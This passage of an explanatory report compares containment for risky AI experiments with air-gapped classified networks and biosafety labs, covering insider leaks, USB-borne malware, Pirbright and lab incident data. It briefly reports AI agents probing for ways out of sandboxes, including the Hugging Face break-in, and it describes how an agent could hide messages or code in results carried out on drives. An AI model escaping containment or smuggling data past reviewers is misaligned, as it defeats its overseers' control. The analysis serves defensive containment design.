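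Critics can reply that nobody can undo a release. A court can award money and order a thief to delete stolen weights, but it can't be sure that no copy remains. Contracts also usually limit compensation. Amazon's standard customer agreement, for example, caps the company's liability at what the customer paid for the service concerned over the previous 12 months. Large customers may negotiate better terms, but a small testing firm could not pay for a disaster whatever its contract said.

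An invented example shows how much inspection adds. Suppose a safeguard costs an operator $2 million a year and cuts the annual chance of a serious leak by five percentage points. The contract caps damages at $50 million, and the tenant has a 30% chance of discovering and proving a leak. The safeguard saves the operator only 0.05 × 0.3 × $50 million, or $750,000 a year, in expected damages, so it is cheaper for the operator to leave it out. If a leak would cost the tenant $2 billion, the safeguard is worth $100 million a year to the tenant.

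Suppose the contract sets a $5 million penalty for leaving out the safeguard, and an inspector has a 90% chance of noticing that it is missing. Leaving it out then costs the operator $4.5 million on average, so installing it is cheaper. The penalty works because it applies before anything has leaked. It does nothing about faults that an inspector can't see, such as a technician who has taken a bribe or an unknown flaw in the software that separates tenants.

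Contracts with inspection are therefore good enough for safeguards that someone can check in advance, which were the kind mostly involved in the Irregular incidents, but not where a single hidden failure would release something that nobody can get back. For those parts of a high-risk experiment, the developer should keep direct control of the encryption keys, the outgoing connection and the list of people who may enter the room. It can rent power and cooling on ordinary commercial terms, because a failure there is much more likely to stop the experiment than to release anything.

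## What air-gapped classified networks have shown

Governments have stored secrets on isolated networks for decades and defended them against spies with far more time and money than most criminals. Their record is the longest available test of isolation in daily use, but it mostly concerns stolen information rather than misbehaving programs.

### How governments separate secret networks

A government usually runs a separate network for each level of secrecy. The US military has one for unclassified work, another called SIPRNet for information up to Secret, and a third called JWICS for Top Secret. An analyst may have three computers on one desk, one for each network.

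Before staff can use classified computers in a room, officials inspect and accredit it under building standards like those the SL5 draft borrows. Staff must pass a background investigation to get a clearance. To read a document, they also need a work-related reason, a rule known as need-to-know. Drives and discs carry a label with their level of secrecy. If someone connects a blank drive to a Secret computer, staff generally treat the drive as Secret from then on.

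Data still has to move between the networks. In 1973, David Bell and Leonard LaPadula, working on computer security for the US Air Force, set out the rule that a program may read information only at or below its own level and write only at or above it. Unclassified data can therefore move up to a Secret network, but nothing can come back down.

Agencies allow exceptions to the rule because, taken literally, it would keep even a lunch menu typed on a Secret computer classified permanently. The exceptions go through a *guard*, a computer between two networks that passes only approved kinds of file. The guard can check a file's format, search it for forbidden terms and hold it until a trained person has read it.

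The rule protects secrets, but it doesn't stop malware that arrives with data moving up, and it leaves some links in place. *Insiders Doubt 2008 Pentagon Hack Was Foreign Spy Attack* (Shachtman, 2010) describes SIPRNet and JWICS as having very thin connections to the public internet. Such networks are not strictly air-gapped, though people often call them that.

### Removable media

In 2008, someone in the Middle East used a thumb drive to move data from the US military's unclassified network to a classified one. The transfer also carried over a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. *Lynn Outlines Cyber Threats, Defensive Measures* (Daniel, 2010) reports that William Lynn, then deputy defense secretary, called this the most significant breach ever of US military computers. Lynn also admitted, in remarks reported by CHDS, a US centre for homeland security studies, that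 the Defense Department had not thought anyone could penetrate its classified networks.

The worm was unsophisticated, and Shachtman reports that it was a variant of a three-year-old program that the security company Symantec had rated a very low risk. The Pentagon still took nearly 14 months to remove it. General Kevin Chilton, who led US Strategic Command, asked how many computers the military had on its network and had no answer after more than a month. The Defense Department had about seven million computing devices on 15,000 networks.

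The Pentagon banned thumb drives from November 2008 to February 2010. It then allowed them under strict conditions, including government purchase and ownership of the device, according to a 2010 statement, *Federal Times clarification USB policy*. The department also sped up installation of software that detects threats on individual computers, and made security training and updates mandatory.

Nobody has established publicly whether any secrets got out. Lynn blamed a foreign intelligence service, but officers who had worked on the clean-up told Shachtman that the evidence was never clear. The limited internet connections would have made it hard for the worm to send anything to its makers, so the isolation may have protected the secrets even after the worm got in.

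The Stuxnet worm, which security researchers discovered in June 2010, physically damaged centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium, at Iran's Natanz plant. The plant's control computers had no internet connection, so removable drives probably carried the worm in. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, estimated that Stuxnet may have destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges. It also spread far beyond the plant, and by late September 2010 Symantec had counted roughly 100,000 infected computers, about 40% of them outside Iran. Microsoft patched the Windows flaws that Stuxnet exploited, but an isolated plant gets the patches only when someone carries them in.

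The widest public survey of such malware, by the Slovak security company ESET (2021), compared 17 sets of tools that attackers had built over about 15 years to cross air gaps. Four of them became publicly known in the first half of 2020. All 17 were designed for espionage, attacked Windows computers, and used USB drives to carry data across the gap. More than 75% relied on two familiar weaknesses in how Windows handles files on a drive. Changing a setting removes one of them, and Microsoft has repeatedly patched the other.

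In most of these attacks, the attackers first infected an internet-connected computer and waited for someone to carry a drive from it to the isolated network. Less often, they apparently had a collaborator on site bring the drive in. A laboratory can counter both methods by allowing only its own drives, scanning them on a separate machine and recording who carries them.

Attackers have continued to use this route. Help Net Security's *GoldenJackal APT group breaches air-gapped systems in Europe* reports that GoldenJackal, which spies on governments and diplomats, attacked a South Asian embassy in Belarus in 2019 and a government organisation in a European Union country from May 2022 to March 2024. By the later campaign, the group had replaced its tools with a set that gave infected machines different jobs, according to ESET's *GoldenJackal APT group, with air-gap-capable tools, targets systems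 in Europe*. Some machines collected files, some passed on commands and others sent the stolen data out. ESET published its findings in October 2024, five years after the attack on the embassy.

### Trusted insiders

Malware has to find a way onto an isolated network, but a cleared employee is already there.

| Person | Position | How the information left | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chelsea Manning, 2010 | Army intelligence analyst | Recordable discs | New limits on removable media |
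| Edward Snowden, 2013 | Contractor running computer systems for the National Security Agency (NSA) | Removable storage | A two-person rule for administrators, and plans to employ far fewer of them |
| Jack Teixeira, 2022–2023 | Air National Guard computer technician | Notes, and later photographs of printed pages | Discipline for 15 people in his unit's chain of command |
| Abraham Lemma, charged in 2023 | Computer contractor at three US agencies | Copied material carried out of secure offices | Guilty plea in November 2026 |
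| Nathan Laatsch, arrested in 2025 | Computer specialist at the Defense Intelligence Agency | Handwritten notes, according to prosecutors | Guilty plea in August 2026 |
| Jian Zhao, arrested in 2025 | Army sergeant | Hard drives, according to the original charges | Guilty plea in November 2026 |

Manning began copying files in early January 2010, while the Pentagon's ban on thumb drives was still in force, using a kind of device the ban had not stopped. After WikiLeaks published the documents, the Pentagon again restricted removable media and file transfers, as *WikiLeaks Disclosures Prompt Defense Department Ban on USB Drives* (Rashid, 2010) reported. It disabled writing to removable media on most of its Secret-level computers but left it enabled on some because units still had to move data.

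Even a complete ban on drives would not have stopped Teixeira, who at first typed up what he had read. His supervisors also failed to act on warnings. They had seen him looking at intelligence unrelated to his job and told him to stop, but they left his access in place. OpenAI's on-call staff made a similar mistake in June 2026.

Four of the six had computer jobs. Administrators and technicians often need broad access to keep a network running, even if they don't need to read the data on it. After Snowden's disclosures, the NSA announced plans to replace about 90% of its system administrators with automation. Automation leaves fewer people to monitor but requires trusting the software that does their work.

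Vetting did not prevent the most recent cases either. Laatsch worked in his agency's Insider Threat Division, which is responsible for catching employees who leak secrets. The FBI arrested him after he left material at an agreed hiding place (Cullum, 2026, *Alexandria man pleads guilty to providing classified information to a foreign government*). Lemma had worked at the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs US spy satellites, and at the State and Justice Departments. He admitted conspiring to spy for Ethiopia (Department of Justice, 2026, *Former U.S. Government Contractor Pleads Guilty to Spying for Ethiopia*). Zhao faces up to ten years in prison for his part in a conspiracy to pass defence information to China (Seck, 2026, *Army sergeant pleads guilty in plot to sell military secrets to China*).

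In October 2026, the FBI arrested a contractor on suspicion of leaking to someone who repeatedly posted classified information to an online publication. The case may soon lead to another conviction, but the Department of Justice's *U.S. Government Contractor Arrested for Allegedly Leaking National Defense Information* (2026) describes only an accusation.

### Higher costs for attackers

The public record suggests that isolation makes an attack slower and more expensive. ESET attributes all 17 sets of tools to advanced persistent threats, the industry's term for skilled groups that pursue a target for a long time, often on behalf of a government. About half of the tools could only bring data out, so their operators could not update them or send them new commands once they were inside. Most of the others accepted only a few simple commands, which arrived only when someone carried a drive across.

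Isolated classified networks still relied on people and data transfers, and in the known cases information got out through one or the other. Alexis Dorais-Joncas, a researcher at ESET, says that air gapping gives extra protection but is "not a silver bullet" against outdated systems and careless habits.

ESET found no confirmed case of attackers using radio, sound, light or heat to cross an air gap. It therefore advises defenders to guard against the methods attackers are known to use before the theoretical ones, which is sensible for a laboratory with a limited budget.

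### Successes that stay secret

All these cases are attacks that someone discovered, so they are a poor guide to how often isolation fails. Nobody outside government knows how many networks went unbreached, how many attacks failed, or how many succeeded unnoticed. Several of the 17 sets of tools ESET studied had been in use for years before anyone exposed them. Security companies usually learn of new malware from reports their software sends automatically, and an isolated computer cannot send them.

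The record can also mislead people about which routes matter. Suppose spies have made 20 successful attacks with USB drives and 20 with radio signals. If investigators discover half of the USB attacks but only one in 50 of the radio attacks, which leave less evidence, the public record would show about ten USB attacks and have a two-in-three chance of showing no radio attacks.

Leaked documents provide a partial check because they show what attackers built, whether or not a victim noticed. Three of ESET's 17 sets are known only from Vault 7, a collection of CIA documents that WikiLeaks began publishing in 2017. These three also used USB drives, which supports ESET's conclusion, though three tools from one agency are a small sample.

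Joshua Schulte, a CIA software engineer, stole the Vault 7 files from a closed network in 2016. An internal CIA review found that the agency might never have learned of the loss if a foreign state had stolen the files and not published them.

The number of prosecutions is equally hard to interpret. Three guilty pleas between August and November 2026 could mean that more insiders are stealing secrets or that investigators are catching more of them. The cases also began at different times, and courts happened to finish them in the same few months.

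### AI models on classified networks

In May 2024, Microsoft announced that it had deployed a model based on GPT-4 for US intelligence agencies on a cloud network with no internet connection. A Microsoft executive called it the first major language model to run fully separated from the internet. *Microsoft reveals AI that lives away from the internet for spies* (Manson, 2024) reports that the project took 18 months and included rebuilding an AI supercomputer in Iowa. About 10,000 people could in theory use the model, but the agencies still had to test and accredit it. OpenAI released the newer GPT-4o 11 days after the service went live.

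Microsoft made the model static, which means it can read the files people give it but doesn't learn from them. If it did, it might repeat one user's secrets to another who had no need to know them.

The installation at Los Alamos National Laboratory, where the United States designs nuclear weapons, went faster. The laboratory announced an agreement with OpenAI in January 2025. That May, OpenAI's representatives arrived with armed guards and locked metal briefcases containing the weights of the o3 model, according to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, which Joshua Keating reported from the laboratory. The representatives installed the model on the Venado supercomputer, which later moved to a classified network. Scientists at Los Alamos and two other nuclear laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, share the machine.

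Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) reported on August 28 that Venado was running o3, which it called OpenAI's latest reasoning model, although OpenAI had released GPT-5 three weeks earlier. The physical delivery had been quick, but an isolated model still falls behind unless someone keeps bringing in new versions.

The move also cut off some research projects that had been using Venado. According to Vox, this was a major reason for buying two more supercomputers, Mission and Vision, one of them for less secret work. Los Alamos had planned to have both running by the summer of 2026. In July, NNSA (2026), the agency responsible for US nuclear weapons, still described them as machines that Hewlett Packard Enterprise would build. A laboratory that moves its only large computer behind an air gap should expect to need a second one outside the gap.

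By 2026, the Pentagon was using commercial models in classified systems so widely that replacing a supplier was a large project. It had a dispute with Anthropic, which wanted its contract to rule out certain uses related to mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. More than six months after the dispute became public, about 90% of the classified work had moved to other companies' models, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research, told reporters that relying on one model had been a mistake because the leading model can change every month.

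Some of the delay has little to do with air gaps. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI service for unclassified work, was due to get ChatGPT in early July 2026 (Konkel and Kelley, 2026, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says*). It arrived on August 31, after what Tucker (2026) describes in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* as months of security testing. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes of work with Claude at home would take four hours on government systems, and blamed missing features, such as the ability to build agents or connect the service to an inbox. This is one anonymous person's estimate, but it suggests that approval rules can slow work considerably even on an unclassified network.

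Supporting an isolated model also takes more effort. With an ordinary online service, the supplier's engineers can diagnose and repair faults remotely. On a classified network, a cleared engineer has to go to the machine, or someone on site has to describe the fault without revealing anything secret. A high-risk experiment would have this problem more often than a finished model, because researchers keep changing the experiment's software.

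### How an AI experiment differs from a classified network

Classified networks are built to protect information from people, and their designers assume that files stay where they are until a person or malware takes them. An AI agent may look for a way out itself, as OpenAI's agents did in 2026.

Such an agent would avoid the delays that hampered the attackers in ESET's survey. Operators of ordinary malware lose contact with it once it crosses the gap, so they often cannot fix problems they did not foresee. Stuxnet's makers dealt with this by writing all the instructions in advance, which required detailed knowledge of the plant. An agent can examine the network it is on, write new code and try again within minutes, without contacting anyone outside.

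An AI agent can't carry a disc out of the building as a human insider can. On a network with no outside connection, it needs a person to move something for it, though that person may not know they are helping it. If staff regularly take results out on drives, the agent could hide a message or a harmful program among the results. The controls that classified networks place on removable media therefore apply to AI experiments with little change. Laboratories need to check outgoing drives for code that could run on the next machine, as well as for secrets.

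The threat of prison doesn't carry over so easily to AI models. Teixeira's 15-year sentence may discourage other technicians, but with a model, punishment can only influence the people in charge of it. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took this view of the Hugging Face break-in, calling it the responsibility of OpenAI's management, "not a bunch of agents" (Yildirim, 2026, *Treasury Secretary Says OpenAI Managers Are to Blame for Hugging Face Breach*).

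AI research also sends much more data across the boundary. A guard with a human reviewer works when analysts release a few documents a day. An agent that writes 50 tokens a second produces about 2,250 words a minute, nine times as fast as a person who reads 250 words a minute. A run with 1,000 agents would need 9,000 reviewers reading at all times.

Classified networks avoid much of this traffic by bringing people to the data. Analysts read secret reports in the secure room and take out only what they have permission to release. A hacking test works the same way if its transcripts stay inside, but this arrangement suits a small team in one building much better than a company with researchers in several cities.

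Training is harder to fit into this system because a model learns from the data it sees. Under Bell and LaPadula's rule, a model trained on Secret data is Secret, and Microsoft avoided the problem by not letting its model learn. A research model that OpenAI never means to release could stay on the isolated network until someone deletes it. But developers train most large models to sell them, so they must eventually take the weights out or let customers send questions in. A guard can search a document for forbidden words, but nobody can yet inspect a trillion weights and certify that they encode no secrets or harmful behavior.

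## What biological containment has shown

Biologists have long worked with material that can spread on its own. A virus can leave a building through a drain, through an air duct or on a worker's sleeve, without anyone deliberately taking it out. A laboratory can't be sealed completely, because air, waste and people have to leave it every day.

### Biosafety levels 1 to 4

*A Review of the Regulatory Framework for Handling Animal Pathogens* (2007), which Callaghan led for the British government, describes two layers of containment. Primary containment is careful technique, protective clothing and devices such as safety cabinets, which are enclosed workbenches with filtered air. Secondary containment is the building itself and its procedures for entry, air and waste. The four biosafety levels combine both layers in increasing strength, each building on the one below, as RAND's security levels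 do.

| Level | Typical agent | Practices and equipment | Building |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harmless bacteria used in teaching | Open bench, hand washing | Ordinary laboratory with a sink |
| 2 | Salmonella | Trained staff, restricted entry, a safety cabinet for work that might splash or create a mist | Self-closing doors, equipment for sterilising waste |
| 3 | Tuberculosis bacteria | Safety cabinets for all work with the live agent | Two sets of doors, air that flows inward |
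| 4 | Ebola virus | Full-body suits with their own air supply, or sealed cabinets | Separate building or sealed zone, with its own air and waste systems |

The right containment level depends on the work as well as the organism. The World Health Organization (WHO) warns against assuming that an organism's risk group directly determines the level, because the procedure and the skill of the staff also affect the risk. The main American manual, CDC's *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*, is advisory and recommends that laboratories assess the risk of each protocol.

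Much of this work also needs approval before it starts. In the United States, a biosafety committee at each institution reviews experiments with engineered genetic material. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest public funder of medical research, wants to extend this oversight to natural pathogens and toxins. The draft in NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) would require each committee to have at least five members, including two with no other tie to the institution, and nobody could approve their own project. Approval would last at most three years. Institutions would have to publish the committee's minutes and incident reports.

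The draft also covers organisms too new to have an established containment level. NIH would have to set the minimum level before the local committee could approve the work. However, the policy would bind only institutions that receive NIH money. NIH (2026) planned to publish the final version in the fall.

### The escape at Pirbright

In 2007, the only two British facilities licensed to handle foot-and-mouth virus shared a site at Pirbright, in Surrey. The virus causes a highly contagious disease of cattle, sheep and pigs, and an epidemic in 2001 had cost the country about £8 billion. The Institute for Animal Health, a publicly funded laboratory, studied small amounts of the virus. Merial, a private company, grew it in 6,000-litre batches to make vaccine. A public research council owned the site and leased it to the institute, which sublet part of it to Merial. Defra, the environment ministry,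 licensed and inspected both organisations and was also a major customer of the institute.

Liquid waste went through three stages:

1. Each organisation disinfected its own waste with chemicals.
2. Underground pipes, partly shared, carried the waste across the institute's land.
3. The institute's treatment plant disinfected it again, held it for 24 hours and released it to the sewer.

The first stage could leave some virus alive, so the pipes had to be as leakproof as the laboratories. Spratt (2007), in *Independent Review of the safety of UK facilities handling foot-and-mouth disease virus*, estimated that about a billion infectious units from two batches Merial grew that July would have entered the pipe even if the disinfectant had destroyed 99.99% of the virus in the waste. Half the cattle that inhale 12.5 units become infected. Merial's site director thought it very likely that live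 virus was getting into the drain. The institute's biological safety officer did not know this, although the institute ran the treatment plant.

Some of the pipes were about 50 years old. *Foot and Mouth outbreak in Surrey* (2007), from the Health and Safety Executive, the workplace safety regulator, lists cracks, tree roots and unsealed manholes. The institute, Merial, Defra and the site's owner had been writing to each other about replacing the pipes since 2003. They could not agree on the cost or on how much of the pipework Merial was responsible for, and plans for a £121 million rebuilding of the site delayed agreement further.

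Heavy rain fell on July 20. Investigators think that virus from the drains reached the surface and stuck to the wheels or loads of construction lorries. Several lorries carrying uncovered soil then drove along the lane that led to a farmer's cattle, about 4.5 kilometres from the site. The farmer reported sick animals on the evening of August 2, and a vet examined them early the next morning. Tests confirmed the disease later that day, and the government banned livestock movements throughout Great Britain.

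Officials declared the outbreak over on September 8, but tests confirmed another case four days later. The virus had already spread, unnoticed, to a farm outside the zone vets were watching. *Foot and Mouth Disease 2007* (Anderson, 2008) counts eight infected premises in all and reports Defra's estimates that the outbreak cost the ministry £47 million and the livestock industry £100 million.

Nobody has proved this chain of events. Spratt had no direct evidence of virus in the soil, and the two organisations' strains were too alike to show which one had escaped. But both had been using the outbreak strain, which scientists did not believe was circulating in nature. Inspectors found no fault in the laboratories' air filters or pressure systems, so the failure was apparently in an old drain rather than in these more sophisticated barriers.

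### Separate work on shared infrastructure

Each organisation at Pirbright could point to something it had done properly, but nobody made sure that the pipe between Merial and the final treatment plant was sound. The safety regulator's final report, as summarised in Farmers Weekly's *Foot and mouth disease outbreak reports published* (2007), found that Merial had met its duty to treat its waste before discharging it. The institute ran the final treatment plant. Defra's inspector knew that live virus was probably entering the drains but trusted that plant to kill it. Two government bodies had divided the inspection of Merial between them without exchanging reports.

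The inquiries proposed different remedies. Spratt wanted each organisation to take full responsibility for its own safety, so that neither depended on the other. Callaghan wanted a "controlling mind", a person or body with final responsibility for biosecurity across the site. Separation is safer where a laboratory can afford it, because one organisation's mistake is then less likely to cause an accident at another. Where experiments have to share something, such as a data centre's management network, Callaghan's remedy makes more sense. Whoever is in charge must know what every user sends through the shared part and be able to stop all users. Ownership alone is not enough. OpenAI owned its package service, but its staff still misjudged what agents were doing with it.

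The load on the drain had also changed. Engineers had designed the drain before vaccine production grew to an industrial scale, and nobody had rebuilt it to match. An AI developer has the same problem when a service built for harmless experiments starts serving a much more capable model. The developer should review shared services whenever the model or the task changes, even if the service has stayed the same.

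Callaghan also found that Defra had a conflict of interest as both regulator and customer. He concluded that an independent regulator would at least have asked for confirmation that the drains worked. A Defra official, Nick Coulson, told MPs that the site's managers were responsible for biosecurity and that regulation had not caused the release. The *Sixth Report* of the Select Committee on Innovation, Universities, Science and Skills nevertheless treats the regulator's failings as an apparent contributing factor. The maximum fine for breaching the licence was £5,000, though the government could also suspend the licence.

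Merial got permission to resume production on November 6. On November 19, a faulty valve let live virus into the drains again, but the improved pipes contained it. Anderson found that nobody had told the institute that Merial was back in production, although the licence required an agreement on sharing such information. The improved pipes helped because they did not depend on Merial's valves or on good communication. OpenAI's July repair, by contrast, relied on the package service having no more unknown flaws.

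### How often pathogens escape

Pirbright is unusually well documented, and records of other incidents are much patchier. *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* cites a worldwide review of laboratory infections and escapes from 2000 to 2021, which found 309 cases involving 51 pathogens. Eight of the cases were fatal, and staff errors in following procedures accounted for 69.3% of the total. Three-quarters of the escapes involved pathogens in the second most dangerous of four risk groups.

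Counts are much higher where laboratories have to report. Canada requires reporting, and *Canadian laboratory incidents with human pathogens and toxins* (Balbontin, Gauthier and colleagues, 2024) gives a count of 928 reported events from 2016 to 2022. For the United States, *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* gives 639 release reports from 2004 to 2010.

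| Place and period | What the figure covers | Reports or cases | Infections among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worldwide, 2000–2021 | Published infections and escapes | 309 | Most of them |
| Canada, 2016–2022 | Events that laboratories reported | 928, including 361 confirmed exposures | A small share |
| United States, 2004–2010 | Reported releases of the most tightly regulated pathogens and toxins | 639 | 11, with no deaths or onward spread |

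Canadian figures suggest that the worldwide review missed most infections. *Laboratory-acquired infections in Canada from 2016 to 2021* (El Jaouhari, Striha and colleagues, 2022) describes nine incidents that led to infections, or 1.5 a year. The worldwide review found about 14 cases a year. If that were the world total, Canada would account for roughly a tenth of it with about half a percent of the world's population. Canada has more laboratories per person than most countries, but probably not 20 times as many.

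*High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* explains that no existing list is complete, partly because case reports rely on self-reporting. *A Review of Laboratory-Acquired Infections in the Asia-Pacific* points out that even a known infection may have no known cause. The 69.3% figure for staff errors is therefore a rough guide. An investigator can identify a skipped step more easily than a brief, invisible leak of contaminated air.

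Experience and expensive buildings help, but they don't prevent every accident. Most of the people infected in the nine Canadian incidents were highly educated and had worked with pathogens for years. In 2003 and 2004, after the SARS epidemic, the virus infected laboratory workers six times: once in Singapore, once in a level 4 laboratory in Taiwan, and four times at a single level 3 laboratory in Beijing. The Beijing infections spread outside the laboratory, and the mother of one researcher died. Investigators suspected that the source was virus that staff had wrongly believed to be dead.

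The United States had a similar series of failures in 2014. In June, staff at a Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) laboratory sent anthrax bacteria they thought they had killed to colleagues who were not equipped to handle live samples. Dozens of employees might have been exposed, though none fell ill. In July, workers found forgotten vials of smallpox virus from the 1950s in a storage room on the NIH campus. The CDC then disclosed that it had sent another laboratory a sample of mild bird flu contaminated with a far more dangerous strain. Some CDC staff had known about the contamination for about six weeks before the agency's leaders heard.

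In the anthrax, bird flu and Beijing cases, people worked with dangerous material outside proper containment because they believed it was harmless, so better doors and filters would not have helped. The mistake resembles the one in Irregular's tests, where everyone believed the environment was offline. In both fields, the remedy is to test the belief. A biologist can check that nothing grows from a supposedly dead sample before releasing it, and CDC's current manual has an appendix on verifying this. An AI laboratory can test for a connection before each run.

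### Secure research environments

Some biological research uses sensitive data. Health records can identify patients, and certain data about viruses could help someone make a more dangerous one. In a *secure research environment*, approved users analyse the data inside a protected system, and staff check every result before it leaves.

OpenSAFELY, which a team at the University of Oxford and its partners built in 2020 for research on COVID-19, is one of the strictest. It works with the family doctors' records of most people in England:

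1. A researcher proposes a specific study, and NHS England decides whether to approve it.
2. The researcher writes the analysis program using invented records with the same structure as the real ones.
3. The program runs on the real records, on computers belonging to the companies that already store them. The researcher never sees an individual patient's record, and the system publishes a log of every run.
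4. The researcher views summary results in a restricted area, removes small numbers that could identify someone, and asks for permission to release the rest.
5. Two trained checkers review the results before anything leaves.

Checking is difficult because two tables that identify no one separately can reveal something about a person when compared. Suppose one table lists 40 people in a town with a rare disease, and a later table that excludes everyone over 90 lists 39. Together they reveal that exactly one person over 90 has the disease, which a checker who sees only the second table might miss. Rounding both figures to the nearest five hides the difference.

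The arrangement also slows research. A program that worked on invented records can fail on real ones, and the researcher has to find the fault without seeing the data that caused it. Researchers also have to wait for checkers to review results before release. Checkers can read a table in minutes, but they cannot read a trained AI model, which may have memorised individual records. GRAIMATTER, a British research project, recommended in 2022 that secure environments assess this risk before releasing any model.

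The same method could protect transcripts of hacking tests. A researcher who wanted to know how often agents probe their network could write a program to count the attempts, run it inside the isolated site and receive only the totals. The researcher would never need to read a working attack. This suits questions defined in advance better than it suits exploration. Investigators made some of the most important discoveries about the July agents by reading transcripts.

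### Tiered access to pathogen data

Biologists have traditionally published their data for anyone to use, but AI has made some more cautious. In October 2025, *Science* published a study led by Microsoft researchers on a weakness in the software that DNA suppliers use to spot dangerous orders. Before publication, the researchers worked with suppliers on a fix. They withheld the most sensitive data and code from the paper and gave them to IBBIS, an international biosecurity organisation based in Switzerland. Applicants tell IBBIS who they are and why they want the material, and reviewers decide which tier they may access.

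A proposal in *Science* in February 2026 would apply this idea much more widely. It sets out five "Biosecurity Data Levels", modelled on the biosafety levels. Most biological data would remain open, and the tightest controls would apply to data that could teach an AI model how changes to a virus affect traits such as its ability to spread between people.

The strongest objection to restricting data is that it could slow the scientists who develop vaccines and track outbreaks. Restrictions also can't recall data that is already public, so they are mainly useful for new results. And someone has to decide which data is dangerous, often before anyone knows how it could be used. These are good reasons to keep the restricted tiers small, but weaker reasons to publish everything, because a reviewer can release data later but can't withdraw it once it is public.

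AI laboratories could copy the IBBIS arrangement for the most dangerous findings from their experiments. An outside body would hold the material and could give it to qualified defenders even if the developer preferred to keep an embarrassing result private. But that body would become a target too, and would need protection as strong as the laboratory's.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

Biology's graded containment levels carry over well to AI if developers grade the experiment and not just the model. The same model is less dangerous when it answers questions about history than when it has a command line, reduced safeguards and a week to work. WHO likewise treats risk as depending on the procedure as well as the organism. Grading also keeps costs down, since a laboratory can reserve its isolated machines for the few experiments that need them.

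AI laboratories could also adopt outside approval. NIH's draft keeps researchers from approving their own experiments and gives people from outside the institution a vote. At OpenAI, everyone with a veto over a training run is an employee. On a committee of five or more, the other members could easily outvote two outsiders, but the outsiders would see the evidence before the run started, and published minutes would make their views harder to ignore. An AI laboratory would have to remove dangerous details from the minutes, as the draft allows biological laboratories to do.

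Incident reporting may be the easiest practice to adopt. NIH's draft proposes a national centre that would collect reports of accidents and near misses, remove identifying details and look for patterns. A similar centre for AI might have connected the incidents at Irregular's four customers sooner. But it could have helped only after someone noticed them, and one of Anthropic's incidents went unnoticed from January until August.

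The comparison is weaker where biologists know the hazard in advance. A laboratory that orders tuberculosis bacteria can look up what they do, but a developer learns what a new model can do largely by training and testing it, and so must choose the containment before knowing the hazard. A sensible default, based on NIH's treatment of new organisms, is to start with strict containment and relax it only when there is evidence that this is safe. For the more dangerous pathogens, the draft requires NIH's consent as well as the local committee's. This would be expensive for AI, because every large training run produces something new. Developers could reduce the cost by using results from smaller models to predict which runs need the strictest conditions.

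The greatest difference between pathogens and AI agents is that pathogens don't plan. Spratt thought that the Pirbright drain had probably leaked for months or years before 2007 without causing an outbreak. To cause one, the virus had to survive in the soil, reach the surface and travel to susceptible animals, all by chance. An AI agent can search for a gap and use it immediately, as OpenAI's model did in September during a single task. A long period without accidents is therefore much weaker evidence of safety in an AI laboratory than in a biological one, especially after a more capable model arrives. Pirbright's contractor tested the air filters once a year, which may be adequate against a virus, but a sandbox needs testing by something that tries to get out.

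An escaped virus can be easier to trace than stolen model weights. Foot-and-mouth virus mutates as it spreads, and in 2007 scientists used small genetic differences between samples to work out which farm had infected which. They also predicted the existence of an infected farm that nobody had found yet. Stolen weights are exact copies, so they don't reveal which server they came from. A developer could partly make up for this by adding tiny, harmless differences to each stored copy, although a thief who knew about the differences might be able to remove them.
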